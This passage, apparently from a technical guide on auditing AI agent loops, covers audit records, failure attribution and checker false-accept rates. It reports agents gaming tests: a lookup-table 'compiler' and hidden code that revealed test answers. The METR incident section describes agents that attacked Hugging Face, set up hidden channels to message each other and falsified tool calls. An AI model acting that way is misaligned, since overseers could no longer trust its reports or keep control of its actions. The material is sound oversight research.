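| separate encrypted storage | everything, with the key | the content, if somebody destroys the key |
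| tiered retention | everything at first, later only the fields in the longer tier | questions about content that arise late |

If the harness redacts a field that a rule requires, the auditor can't fully check the rule. Consistent placeholders partly solve this. If the harness writes "customer-email-1" wherever a customer's email address occurs, the auditor can see whether the same placeholder appears in the outgoing call. This works only if the harness recognises the address every time, and it may miss one that the worker has encoded or split in two. The harness could also check the rule before redacting and save the result with the rule's version, but the auditor would then have the harness's conclusion without the evidence for it.

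A digest of the outgoing call would not show whether the rule was followed either, because it can only confirm a match with the whole text. A plain digest of a short value can also reveal the value. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone who obtains the digest of one can compute the digests of all of them and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, for the fixed identifiers in their records. An auditor then needs the key, or help from someone who has it, to check a value.

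One proposal is to keep full texts in a separate store with encryption or access control, and only pointers and hashes in the main log. This keeps the most for an audit and also makes deletion easier. If the log's hash chain covers only the texts' digests, the chain still verifies after the team deletes a text, whereas the deletion would look like tampering if the chain covered the texts themselves. If each run had its own encryption key, destroying that key would make the run's text unreadable everywhere, including in old backups.

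Even with encrypted storage, most teams will need to keep some records longer than others. A team might keep full texts for 90 days and the structured fields for two years. The right periods depend on how late questions arrive. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose customer complains about a chatbot's mortgage advice months after the model went live. Under the 90-day schedule, investigators could probably still establish which version was running and who had approved it, but not what it told the customer.

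Teams should keep some records longer than the normal schedule allows. They should suspend deletion for any run in dispute. Shah and Kathrotia argue that if text from a run has entered an agent's long-term memory, the source must remain available for as long as the memory does, because a later session may act on that memory. Teams that keep full texts of failed runs for a longer period should do the same for a random sample of passed runs, because false accepts are among the runs that passed.

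### A minimum field list

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires each decision record to show who acted, under what authority, on what, under which policy and with what outcome. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) adds identifiers that link a claim of completion to its evidence, the verification result and the decision to accept it. Ojewale and colleagues write about the development and release of models rather than agent runs, but their principle that approvals and waivers should be separate entries, each with its reason and scope, also applies to agent loops, for example when an operator raises a spending limit halfway through a run.

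The list below combines these requirements with the failures described earlier. A record can hold a digest in place of a large text if the full text is stored separately.

| Record | Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| all three | run identifier and attempt number | Which entries belong together? |
| | time and position in the log | What happened first? |
| | process that wrote the entry | Is this an observation or the worker's claim? |
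| attempt trace | context sent to the model | What did the worker know? |
| | model version that responded | Which model did the work? |
| | each tool call, with arguments, result and a linking identifier | What did the worker do, and where did a value come from? |
| | refusals, approvals and waivers, with the rule, the person and the exact object | Who or what allowed the action? |
| | file states before and after | What changed? |
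| | worker's final report | What did the worker claim? |
| evaluation record | digest of the work examined | Did the checker judge the version that the loop delivered? |
| | requirement | What did the work have to meet? |
| | checker's code, inputs and settings | Could somebody repeat the check? |
| | items expected, items examined and full output | Did the check cover everything it should? |
| | verdict and the mechanism that decided | Who or what accepted the work? |
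| budget outcome | limits applied, and who set or changed them | What was the loop allowed to use? |
| | amounts used, with the prices applied | Did it stay within its limits? |
| | stop state and reason | Why did it stop? |
| | identifier of the last evaluation record | Which verdict, if any, supports the result? |

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, and most have a counterpart here. One exception is a label for how far the harness trusts the source of a piece of content. Records for a loop that reads web pages or emails from strangers should include this label, while a loop confined to one team's repository may not need it. The list here also omits the model's recorded reasoning, which is useful where it exists but isn't needed to answer any of these questions.

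Before relying on any such list, a team can write down its own rules and test whether the records of one finished run are enough to tell if each rule was followed. If they aren't enough for a rule such as "no merge without prior approval", the team can add the missing field before the next run.

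## Tracing a failure to its cause

A log can contain every field on this list and still not show why an attempt failed. The records of attempt 2 in the constructed example show the full sequence of events up to the crash on an empty order, but an auditor could blame at least three of these events. The edit at step 3 contained the code that crashed, the test run at step 5 skipped the case that would have exposed the bug, and the checker's feedback after attempt 1 mentioned only the discount.

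Researchers define failure attribution as identifying the step responsible for a failed run from the run's record. If several agents shared the work, it also includes identifying the agent that took that step.

### What counts as the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step through a correction. Take a failed run, correct the mistake at one step, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a "decisive error". A run may contain several, so they choose the earliest:

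responsible step = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* turns failure into success.

On attempt 2 this points to the edit at step 3, since a correct edit there would have passed both cases. But the result depends on how much a correction is allowed to change. Replacing the refused edit at step 2 with a perfect repair of the program would also make the attempt pass. Step 2 would then be the earliest decisive error, even though the harness blocked that edit, so it changed nothing.

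*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure to the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If a later check is supposed to catch a mistake but misses it, the check is responsible. Under this rule the edit at step 3 is no longer responsible, because the worker could still have run both cases and repaired the crash. The responsible step is the partial test run at step 5 or, on a strict reading, the final report, after which the worker could change nothing.

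A developer might want both answers, one to improve how the worker writes code and the other to improve how it tests. An auditor who looks only at attempt 2 won't trace the failure to the checker's feedback under either definition, so in an agent loop the search has to include earlier attempts.

The step that caused a failure may also come well before any sign of trouble. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a trace distinguishes where a fault originated, where it took effect and where the first deviation became visible. On attempt 2, the faulty code entered the program at 10:06, but nothing revealed the crash until the checker ran three minutes later.

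### How often methods find it

In the first tests, language models were poor at tracing a failure to its cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected Who&When, a set of 184 failures of systems in which several agents share a task. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models then looked for the mistake by reading each log whole, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain it. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. On logs from the one hand-built system in the collection, no method found the exact step in more than 8.8% of cases. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) published 148 traces with errors marked and classified by people, and the best model scored 11%.

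Such collections are small for training a model, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, labelled runs automatically. For each failed run, a model given the right answer proposed a small correction to one step after another, and the system continued from each corrected step. They labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the cause of the failure. They also damaged one step in successful runs and kept the results that then failed. This produced over 2,000 labelled runs, and a small model trained on them outperformed much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

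Chen and colleagues then built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three systems. Who&When contains only what each agent wrote, but TraceElephant also includes what each agent received and metadata such as the system's configuration. The table shows how often an agent that could search these traces and knew the correct answer to each task named the right component and the exact step.

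| Information available | Component found | Step found |
|---|---|---|
| outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| full trace | 66% | 30% |
| full trace, with reruns | 67% | 33% |

Inputs help because outputs show what each component did but not what information it had at the time. The gain from reruns is small. The percentages correspond to 73 correctly located steps with reruns and 67 without. For SWE-agent, the single-agent coding harness in the collection and the closest of the three to an agent loop's worker, reruns raised the number from 13 to 15 of 44.

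Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in runs of one system, Magentic-One, where methods located 8% of the responsible steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may show no effect until later work fails. An auditor who reads backwards from a failure could therefore mistake a late symptom for the cause.

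Several things make these percentages hard to interpret. *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25.1 candidate steps per run in the two multi-agent parts of TraceElephant, so a random guess would be right roughly 4% of the time. But responsible steps cluster at certain positions, so a method can score higher by guessing a common position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures the improvement over guessing by position. The labels are also uncertain. TraceElephant's annotators initially scored 0.64 for agreement on the responsible step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chen and colleagues compared models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

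*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a later method that located 50.0% of the steps and 72.3% of the agents responsible for failures. The method filters the record down to likely candidates before a model reads it, while keeping the context of each call. This result improves on the earlier 33% only if both methods were tested on the same runs.

Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and tested which records led to the right step. Their detailed records did so in 98.3% of cases, a log of tool calls alone in 16.7%, and OpenTelemetry spans in 10.8%. Because the faults were planted, the 98.3% is not comparable with other results, but the comparison with ordinary logs is still informative.

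For failures that nobody planted, a step named by one of these methods is a lead that the auditor still has to test.

### LEDGER: from a conclusion back to its evidence

An auditor can also start from what the agent claimed and work backwards. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside an agent session and turns its log into a graph. Ordinary code extracts the log entries that form the bottom layer. A language model groups these into pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases, such as inspection or validation. Files, patches and plots have their own nodes. The model also links the nodes and gives each link one of six labels: frames, uses, produces, informs, supports or checked_by.

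In one example, OpenAI's Codex had to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. Codex reported that it had finished, and the "supports" links connected this claim to the changed files, the documentation update, a test run, a check that Python could import the function and a review of the final changes.

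Further back, the graph shows that Codex wrote the function in two stages. The first version passed the tests. Codex then checked how the library's existing functions handle missing points, added a guard for them, wrote a test for the guard and ran the tests again. The final code contains one function, and the final message mentions one passing run. A reviewer with the graph can see that the first run tested the visiting order and the later test covered the guard.

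Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions, this one and an analysis of air-quality data. They did not test whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with it. The language model can group entries wrongly or draw a false link, so the interface keeps the original log entries visible. They left for later work the question of whether the same session would produce the same graph twice.

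An agent loop can create some of these links without using a model. If evaluation record 3 contains the digest of the delivered files, a program can link the result "done" to the check that supports it. Such a link shows the evidence for a claim, but the auditor has to run an experiment to find out what would have happened if a step had gone differently.

### Changing one step and running again

The auditor restores the run to the moment before the suspected step, changes that step and lets the worker continue. This tests an explanation of the original run and does not recover the run itself. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes the procedure for an environment that always responds in the same way:

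1. Repeat the recorded actions up to the suspected step, and confirm that every response matches the record byte for byte.
2. Take a different action at that step.
3. Let the same model continue with the same settings, and have the checker judge the result.
4. Return to the same point and do all this with the original action, as a placebo.

The effect of the change is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one. The placebo is necessary because the model's later answers vary, so some reruns would succeed even without the change.

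Suppose an auditor suspects the partial test run at step 5 and replaces it with a command that runs both cases. The checker passes the work in 14 of 20 continuations with the new command and in 5 of 20 with the original, where the worker sometimes detects the skipped case by itself. The success rate rises 45 percentage points, from 25% to 70%, but with so few runs the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 73 points. A single successful rerun would have shown very little, because one in four continuations succeeds even with the original command. At a hypothetical $0.20 each, the 40 continuations would cost $8.00, about six times as much as the original run.

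Some of AgenTracer's labels may point to a step before the real mistake. Its published algorithm reruns each corrected step once and stops at the first success. If a quarter of reruns succeeded by luck, the search would stop at one of the first three harmless steps 58% of the time.

In the example, a correct edit at step 3 might raise the success rate to 100% even if that step wasn't the only cause of the failure. If a run contains two mistakes and either would make it fail, correcting one alone changes nothing, so both look harmless. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a method for dividing an effect between steps that interact. To test a step, it draws a new action from the same model instead of choosing a correction, then measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. This shows whether the outcome depended on what the model happened to do at that step. The paper validated its methods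 on synthetic cases with known causes, which are easier to judge than real failures.

Many environments cannot be restored so exactly. For programming and arithmetic tasks, *CausalFlow* (2026) checks a repair by running it, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict whether the changed run would have succeeded. An auditor should label such a result as a prediction. Even a restored environment that matches every recorded response may differ in something the worker had not yet looked at. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore examines which reconstructed situations are fit for later analysis, and does not treat matching responses as evidence that a repair would help.

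### When the logs are missing

All these methods need a trace. Nian and colleagues tested how much an auditor could recover from an agent system's final text after its logs were gone. Their method has to be in place before the agents write. As each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the probabilities of its words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical signal in the text. An auditor with the keys can later slide a window over the text, see which agent's signal fits best and look for the points where the best fit changes from one agent to another.

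The researchers removed the agents' names, the boundaries between their turns and the logs of who had called whom. In groups of four to six agents, they obtained these results:

| What they recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| which agent wrote each token | 82% to 87% |
| where each agent's segment lay (overlap with the true segment) | 81% to 84% |
| which agent's text followed which (similarity to the true order) | 91% to 95% |

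Further tests shuffled the turn boundaries and replaced sensitive information with placeholders. In the test described as full identity removal, the method attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of cases to the right agent, against 0% to 4.2% for the comparison methods. A random choice among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is close to chance unless the measure is stricter than naming one agent from the group.

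The method would recover little of what an audit of an agent loop needs. It could show which of several agents wrote a passage of a report, but not which commands the worker ran, what the checker decided or how much the run cost. Nian and colleagues, who tested their own tool, say that it cannot check rules or repair altered records. A team that uses a hosted model also usually cannot change how the model chooses its words.

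### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders could reconstruct from the records. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to leave each other messages, so the investigators had two main sources:

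| Record | Size | Estimated coverage | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| message board | over 70,000 messages and files | at least 95% of unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal system (OpenAI's estimate) | messages sent by other routes |
| transcripts with the models' raw reasoning | about 1,300 | a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the board | parts lost in resets, runs cut off early, no times for single actions |

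The investigators estimated the transcripts' coverage by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They also reconstructed the missing times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The investigators established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could also explain much of the behaviour. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a passing score, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. According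 to the investigators, OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. Without the raw reasoning, an auditor might have mistaken the attack for an attempt to steal the answers.

This account is plausible, but the investigators could not test it by changing one condition and running the agents again, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and the investigators had no access to it. So it remains unknown whether the same agents would have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been solvable. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. This shows how far its instructions spread, but not whether the attack would have happened without it.

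Agents had also falsified tool calls in an estimated 7% or more of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command when another had run. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications or changes to the message board before OpenAI copied it.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of those they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and although the investigators noticed no lies, they were not confident that they would have detected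 one.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation, supplied the records and could redact the report. But METR states that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned changes would prevent it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months.

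## Judging whether the loop worked as designed

Tracing one failure to its cause does not show how well an agent loop works in general. For that, an auditor needs the records of many runs. Suppose a team gives the loop from the constructed example 100 different repair tasks, one per run, with a limit of three attempts:

| Attempt | Runs that reached it | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
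| 2 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 40 |

The 100 runs took 205 attempts. The checker passed 60 runs, and the other 40 halted at the limit. The 60% success rate that a dashboard might show doesn't establish whether the runs followed the loop's rules, whether the passed work should have passed, or whether sending feedback to the worker helped. A program can use the log to check whether the runs followed the rules. Finding work that passed wrongly requires a better check than the loop's own, and finding out whether the feedback helped requires an experiment.

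### Checking the rules with a program

Most of a loop's rules come down to comparing fields in its records:

| Rule | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| every "done" follows a pass on the delivered work | last verdict; digest of the work examined with digest of the delivered files |
| the checker stayed the same | digests of its code, tests and settings before the run and at every attempt |
| the limits held | attempts, cost and durations with the declared limits |
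| every retry was allowed | previous verdict was "reject"; attempts and money were left |
| the worker ran | model calls, tokens and duration of each worker turn |
| no attempt is missing | attempt numbers have no gaps; each has a trace and an evaluation record, or a recorded reason why the checker never ran |

Each comparison can end in "comply", "violate" or "undecidable", and the program should not count "undecidable" as a pass. The verifier that Bhardwaj and colleagues supply with their harness signals failure to the calling program when it cannot complete a check. It also reports separately whether the hash chain is intact, whether its head matches a copy kept elsewhere and whether the log contains every attempt, because each problem needs a different response.

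Checking that the worker ran can catch runs like those that GitHub marked as successful although the agent had not done the requested work. Lulla and colleagues had to identify these runs by how long the agent step lasted and what it produced. In the repository with 6,290 logged triage runs, the search for issues to triage returned none, so the agent had nothing to do. Ending such a run without calling the agent may be correct, but counting it as a success would make the agent look reliable at work it never did. A report should list these runs separately as "nothing to do".

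A program that checks rules can also pass without checking anything, for example if it opens the wrong folder and finds no runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues searched 2,811 of their own test functions for this kind of mistake and found 14. Three of them were security tests that still passed after the researchers disabled the tools those tests were supposed to examine. The program should therefore print how many runs and attempts it examined. The team can also plant violations in copies of a log, such as a changed digest or an attempt beyond the limit, and confirm that the program finds them.

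If all 100 runs comply and the records are accurate, the auditor knows that the loop delivered only output that its checker had passed and that it stayed within its limits. However, a loop with a poor checker can still satisfy all these rules.

### Measuring undeserved passes

The most direct method is to re-examine the delivered work with a stricter check, such as an engineer's review plus additional tests. If the team does this for all 60 passes and finds 6 wrong, the loop has produced 54 correct repairs. If the team reviews only 20 passes and finds 2 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 30%, or 2 to 18 wrong passes among the 60.

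A team can also damage work on purpose and test whether the checker rejects it. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with their altered copies, for which the alteration itself determined the right verdict. A program damaged 171 of the copies, and five AI agents damaged the other 38 after reading what each loop was for, but without seeing its checker. After the researchers repaired the defects that these copies exposed, the checkers passed none of the 209. This puts the false-accept rate for such damage at no more than 1.8%, with 95% confidence.

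This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers scored the repaired checkers on the same copies that had guided the repairs. To see how much this mattered, they tried new kinds of damage without changing the checkers further. The first program had emptied files or filled them with meaningless text. The new one kept each file's structure but removed its content, leaving, for instance, a contract with every required heading and no text beneath. The checkers accepted 14 of 60 such files (23.3%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 35%).

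Three of the 14 came from a fault the team had already fixed in another checker, which had accepted headings with no text under them. Nobody had applied the fix to the three similar checkers, and the first kind of damage could not expose the fault in them because it removed the headings as well as the text.

The checkers originally passed 21 of the 67 files. The researchers reviewed those 21 and found that seven still met their requirement. One loop, for example, required that tests contain no fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had removed the waits too. The researchers dropped these seven from both numbers, which left 14 of 60, or 23.3%. They did not review the 46 files that the checkers rejected. If some of those also still met their requirement, dropping them too would raise the rate above 23.3%.

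Neither 0% nor 23.3% is the rate at which these checkers pass bad work in normal use, because real workers make different mistakes from a program that empties files. The two results show that a measured rate applies to a particular kind of defect. A team that tests its checker this way should keep at least one kind of damage hidden from the people who repair the checker, and still review a sample of the real work it passes. The test should also include harmless changes, because a checker that rejects everything would never make a false accept. Bhardwaj and colleagues' checkers rejected none of the 62 harmless copies in the first program's set and none of the 35 in the later one.

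A checker can also get worse without anybody editing it, if the files it reads change so that it no longer examines anything important. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose keeping a fixed set of damaged copies and running the checker on them as the repository develops, but they have not yet done this.

### Why repetition adds risk

An agent loop stops at the first pass, so the checker needs to be wrong only once to let bad work through. If the checker wrongly passes a share α of bad attempts, and its errors are independent, the probability that it passes at least one of *m* bad attempts is

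1 − (1 − α)^*m*.

With α = 5% and ten bad attempts, this gives 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The same formula can be applied to the two results from *Bounded Loops*:

| False-accept rate | 1 bad attempt | 3 bad attempts | 10 bad attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.8% | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 23.3% | 23.3% | 55% | 93% |

Two loops with the same worker and checker can deliver work of different quality if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten. Both would show only that the checker passed the work, so a report should include the attempt number with every pass.

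The errors may well not be independent. A fixed test always gives the same verdict on the same program, so a worker that keeps submitting nearly identical programs adds little risk after the first attempt. But a worker can also learn from each rejection what the checker looks for. If it uses this to satisfy the check without doing the task, a false accept becomes more likely with each attempt. If the false-accept rate stays at 5% on every attempt, the total risk of a false accept over ten attempts is between 5%, when the errors always coincide, and 50%, when they never do. If the rate rises from attempt to attempt, the total can be higher still. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest measuring the rate separately for each attempt number, but say they have too few runs to do so.

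Late passes deserve more suspicion even if the checker's error rate hardly changes. Suppose that two of the six wrong passes in the 100 runs occurred at each attempt, and that all the rejected work was in fact bad:

| Attempt | Bad submissions | Wrongly passed | False-accept rate | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 2 | 3% | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| 2 | 47 | 2 | 4% | 2 of 15 (13%) |
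| 3 | 42 | 2 | 5% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Most of the tasks that the worker can solve pass early. By attempt 3, few correct results are left to pass, so the same small number of mistaken passes makes up a large share of the total. An auditor who has time to review only some passes should review a larger fraction of the late ones.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the bad work that coding agents produce themselves while trying to pass a set of tests, rather than bad work introduced artificially through damaged files. Each of its 30 tasks requires a complete program, from a JSON file reader (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as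 the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both at once.

The researchers put each coding agent inside an outer loop that repeatedly refined its program, and they tested three loop designs, including Huntley's. The agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests in most settings, but did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three designs. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among programs with a reference version of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those above 25,000. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the researchers' fitted trend.

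The most extreme case they describe involved a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier candidate in the same run was a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer loop chose the table because it had the higher visible score. A log of this run could satisfy every rule in the table above, with the checker's files unchanged and a valid verdict on the exact version delivered.

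Running the loop for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it on the C compiler by 25 points.

Few of the cases Zhao and colleagues classified were deliberate tricks like the lookup table, although their term for the gap, "reward hacking", suggests intent. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Part of the gap may also reflect the difficulty of combining features. For an auditor, the cause matters less than the fact that the visible tests overstated the quality of the work. Even a gap of zero would not prove the work correct, because the hidden tests don't cover everything.

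A team can audit its own loop the same way by withholding some tests from both the worker and the checker and running them only on delivered work. If the team uses the results to improve the loop, it needs new hidden tests for the next audit, for the same reason that Bhardwaj and colleagues needed new kinds of damage.

### Scoring runs that cheated

After an auditor identifies the undeserved passes, someone still has to decide how to count them. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this decision can matter. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. It sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted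 source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon, which made the interval so wide that it is almost useless.

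The same choice applies, on a smaller scale, to the 100 constructed runs. Whether or not the worker intended to deceive, the team can count the six wrong passes as failures (a success rate of 54 of 100), exclude them (54 of 94, or 57%) or count them as successes (60 of 100). If the loop is supposed to deliver correct repairs, the team should count them as failures. It should choose the rule before it sees the results and report how many runs the choice affects. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three options.

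### What research says about repeated correction

Early evidence on whether models can correct their own work was discouraging. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 evaluation in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside help often failed and sometimes made their answers worse. Reliable external feedback improved the answers. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) summarises work by Olausson and others, who found that GPT-4 benefited substantially from repairing its own code, but that GPT-3.5 often did not improve or got worse. These results are now historical, because the models are several generations old.

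More recent models do better when given test results. Arimbur gave seven models released in 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at short programming problems and returned the error message after each failure. The share of problems solved rose for every model, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one benchmark and by 16 to 30 on another, with most of the gain in the first two repair rounds. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong answer.

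Two features of the experiment make these gains hard to apply to a working loop. The error messages came from the same tests that decided the final score, so the models received hints about exactly what would be scored. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against this and recommends that an experiment use only feedback the deployed loop could obtain. Also, some first attempts failed because the model's reasoning text interfered with extracting its code, so a successful retry after such a failure may not have fixed any programming mistake.

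A comparison with the first attempt also cannot show that the feedback was responsible, because any additional attempt has some chance of success. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these effects with a design borrowed from placebo trials. Three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, tried 378 short programming tasks. After a failure, each had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

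| Condition | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| first attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| fresh attempts, no mention of the failure | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| failed program and a note that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| the same, with written reflection first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, retrying with test output seems to add 12.2 points compared with no retries, but it scores 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. Including the test output made no measurable difference compared with only telling the model that its program was wrong. Verma attributes the lower score to anchoring, since models that saw their failed program reproduced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. For the largest model, the differences between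 fresh attempts and the other retry methods were too small to be significant.

Verma's result shows that the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion, so any team that evaluates its loop has to account for that choice. But Verma worked alone and tested only small models on short functions. The penalty also shrank as the models' first attempts improved, so the result does not show that feedback harms today's strongest agents.

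Some later results favour feedback. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained one model to write tests and another to revise patches in response. The revisions raised the share of resolved issues on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified from 68.3% to 72.6%. With feedback from the benchmark's own tests, the share was 77.6%, which indicates how much could be gained from better feedback, though a deployed loop would not have those tests. These figures compare the revised patches with the first ones, so they don't show how well a second patch written from scratch would have done.

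*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) compares a correcting loop with plain retrying. The loop did better in all three areas tested while running the agent a similar number of times or fewer. On the benchmark Claw-Eval, it needed an average of 1.54 runs per task to exceed the result of three plain tries. But the run counts leave out reflecting on mistakes, combining the lessons and training an adapter (a small addition to the model), so similar counts do not necessarily mean similar total compute.

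Further rounds can also break code that already worked. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), agents gained more from the second round than from the third. From the second round to the third, the pass rate on tests that had passed before the agent's changes fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Logs of ordinary runs cannot establish whether recovering from errors helps agents complete tasks. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some and 20.6% where they recovered from none. The paper presents this as support for the value of recovery. But errors are easier to recover from in easy tasks, which are also easier to complete, and this could account for much of the difference. Agents that recovered from only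 some errors also did no better than those that recovered from none.

Many coding agents nevertheless rely on feedback alone. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of nine agents in which a language model directs the work and found that six, including Codex and Gemini CLI, refine a single attempt and never start an independent one. Results vary so much with the model, the task and the feedback that a team cannot infer from the literature that refining a single attempt is the better choice for its own loop.

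### The 100 runs against fresh attempts

In the constructed set, 40 runs passed on the first attempt and 20 more passed on a retry. To find out whether the feedback led to those 20 passes, the team reruns the same 100 tasks as a control. Each attempt starts in a new session with the original task and no mention of earlier failures. The checker and the limit of three attempts stay the same, and the model's random sampling stays on because otherwise it might return the same program every time. In the control, 58 runs pass, compared with 60 in the original set.

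The loop's lead of 2 is well within what chance could produce. If the two groups had used different tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +16 percentage points. Using the same tasks allows a more precise comparison, based on the tasks where the results differ. If the loop alone passed 9 tasks and the control alone passed 7, the interval would narrow to about −6 to +10 points. These records are therefore consistent with feedback helping somewhat or doing some harm. With different tasks in each group, the team would need roughly 9,500 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

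The pass rate within the loop fell from 40% to 25% to 11%. Harder tasks make up more of what remains at each attempt, so fresh attempts would probably show a decline too. The fall therefore does not show that feedback stopped working.

The team also has to audit the control's passes. The loop made 54 correct repairs in 205 attempts, or 3.8 attempts per correct repair. If only 3 of the control's 58 passes were wrong, the control would have made 55 correct repairs, one more than the loop.

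The same number of attempts can use different numbers of tokens. Feedback makes the prompt longer, and a worker that resumes its old session may process the earlier conversation again. In Verma's test, the condition with written reflection used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as fresh attempts. The fairest control gets the same total budget, even if that allows it more attempts.

A third group could receive only the message that the last attempt failed, which would separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of the rejection itself. Even that message can be informative, since rejecting "yes" on a yes-or-no question leaves only "no". *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that asking small models to try again brought small and inconsistent gains, some of which came from questions with few possible answers.

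### How to treat halted runs

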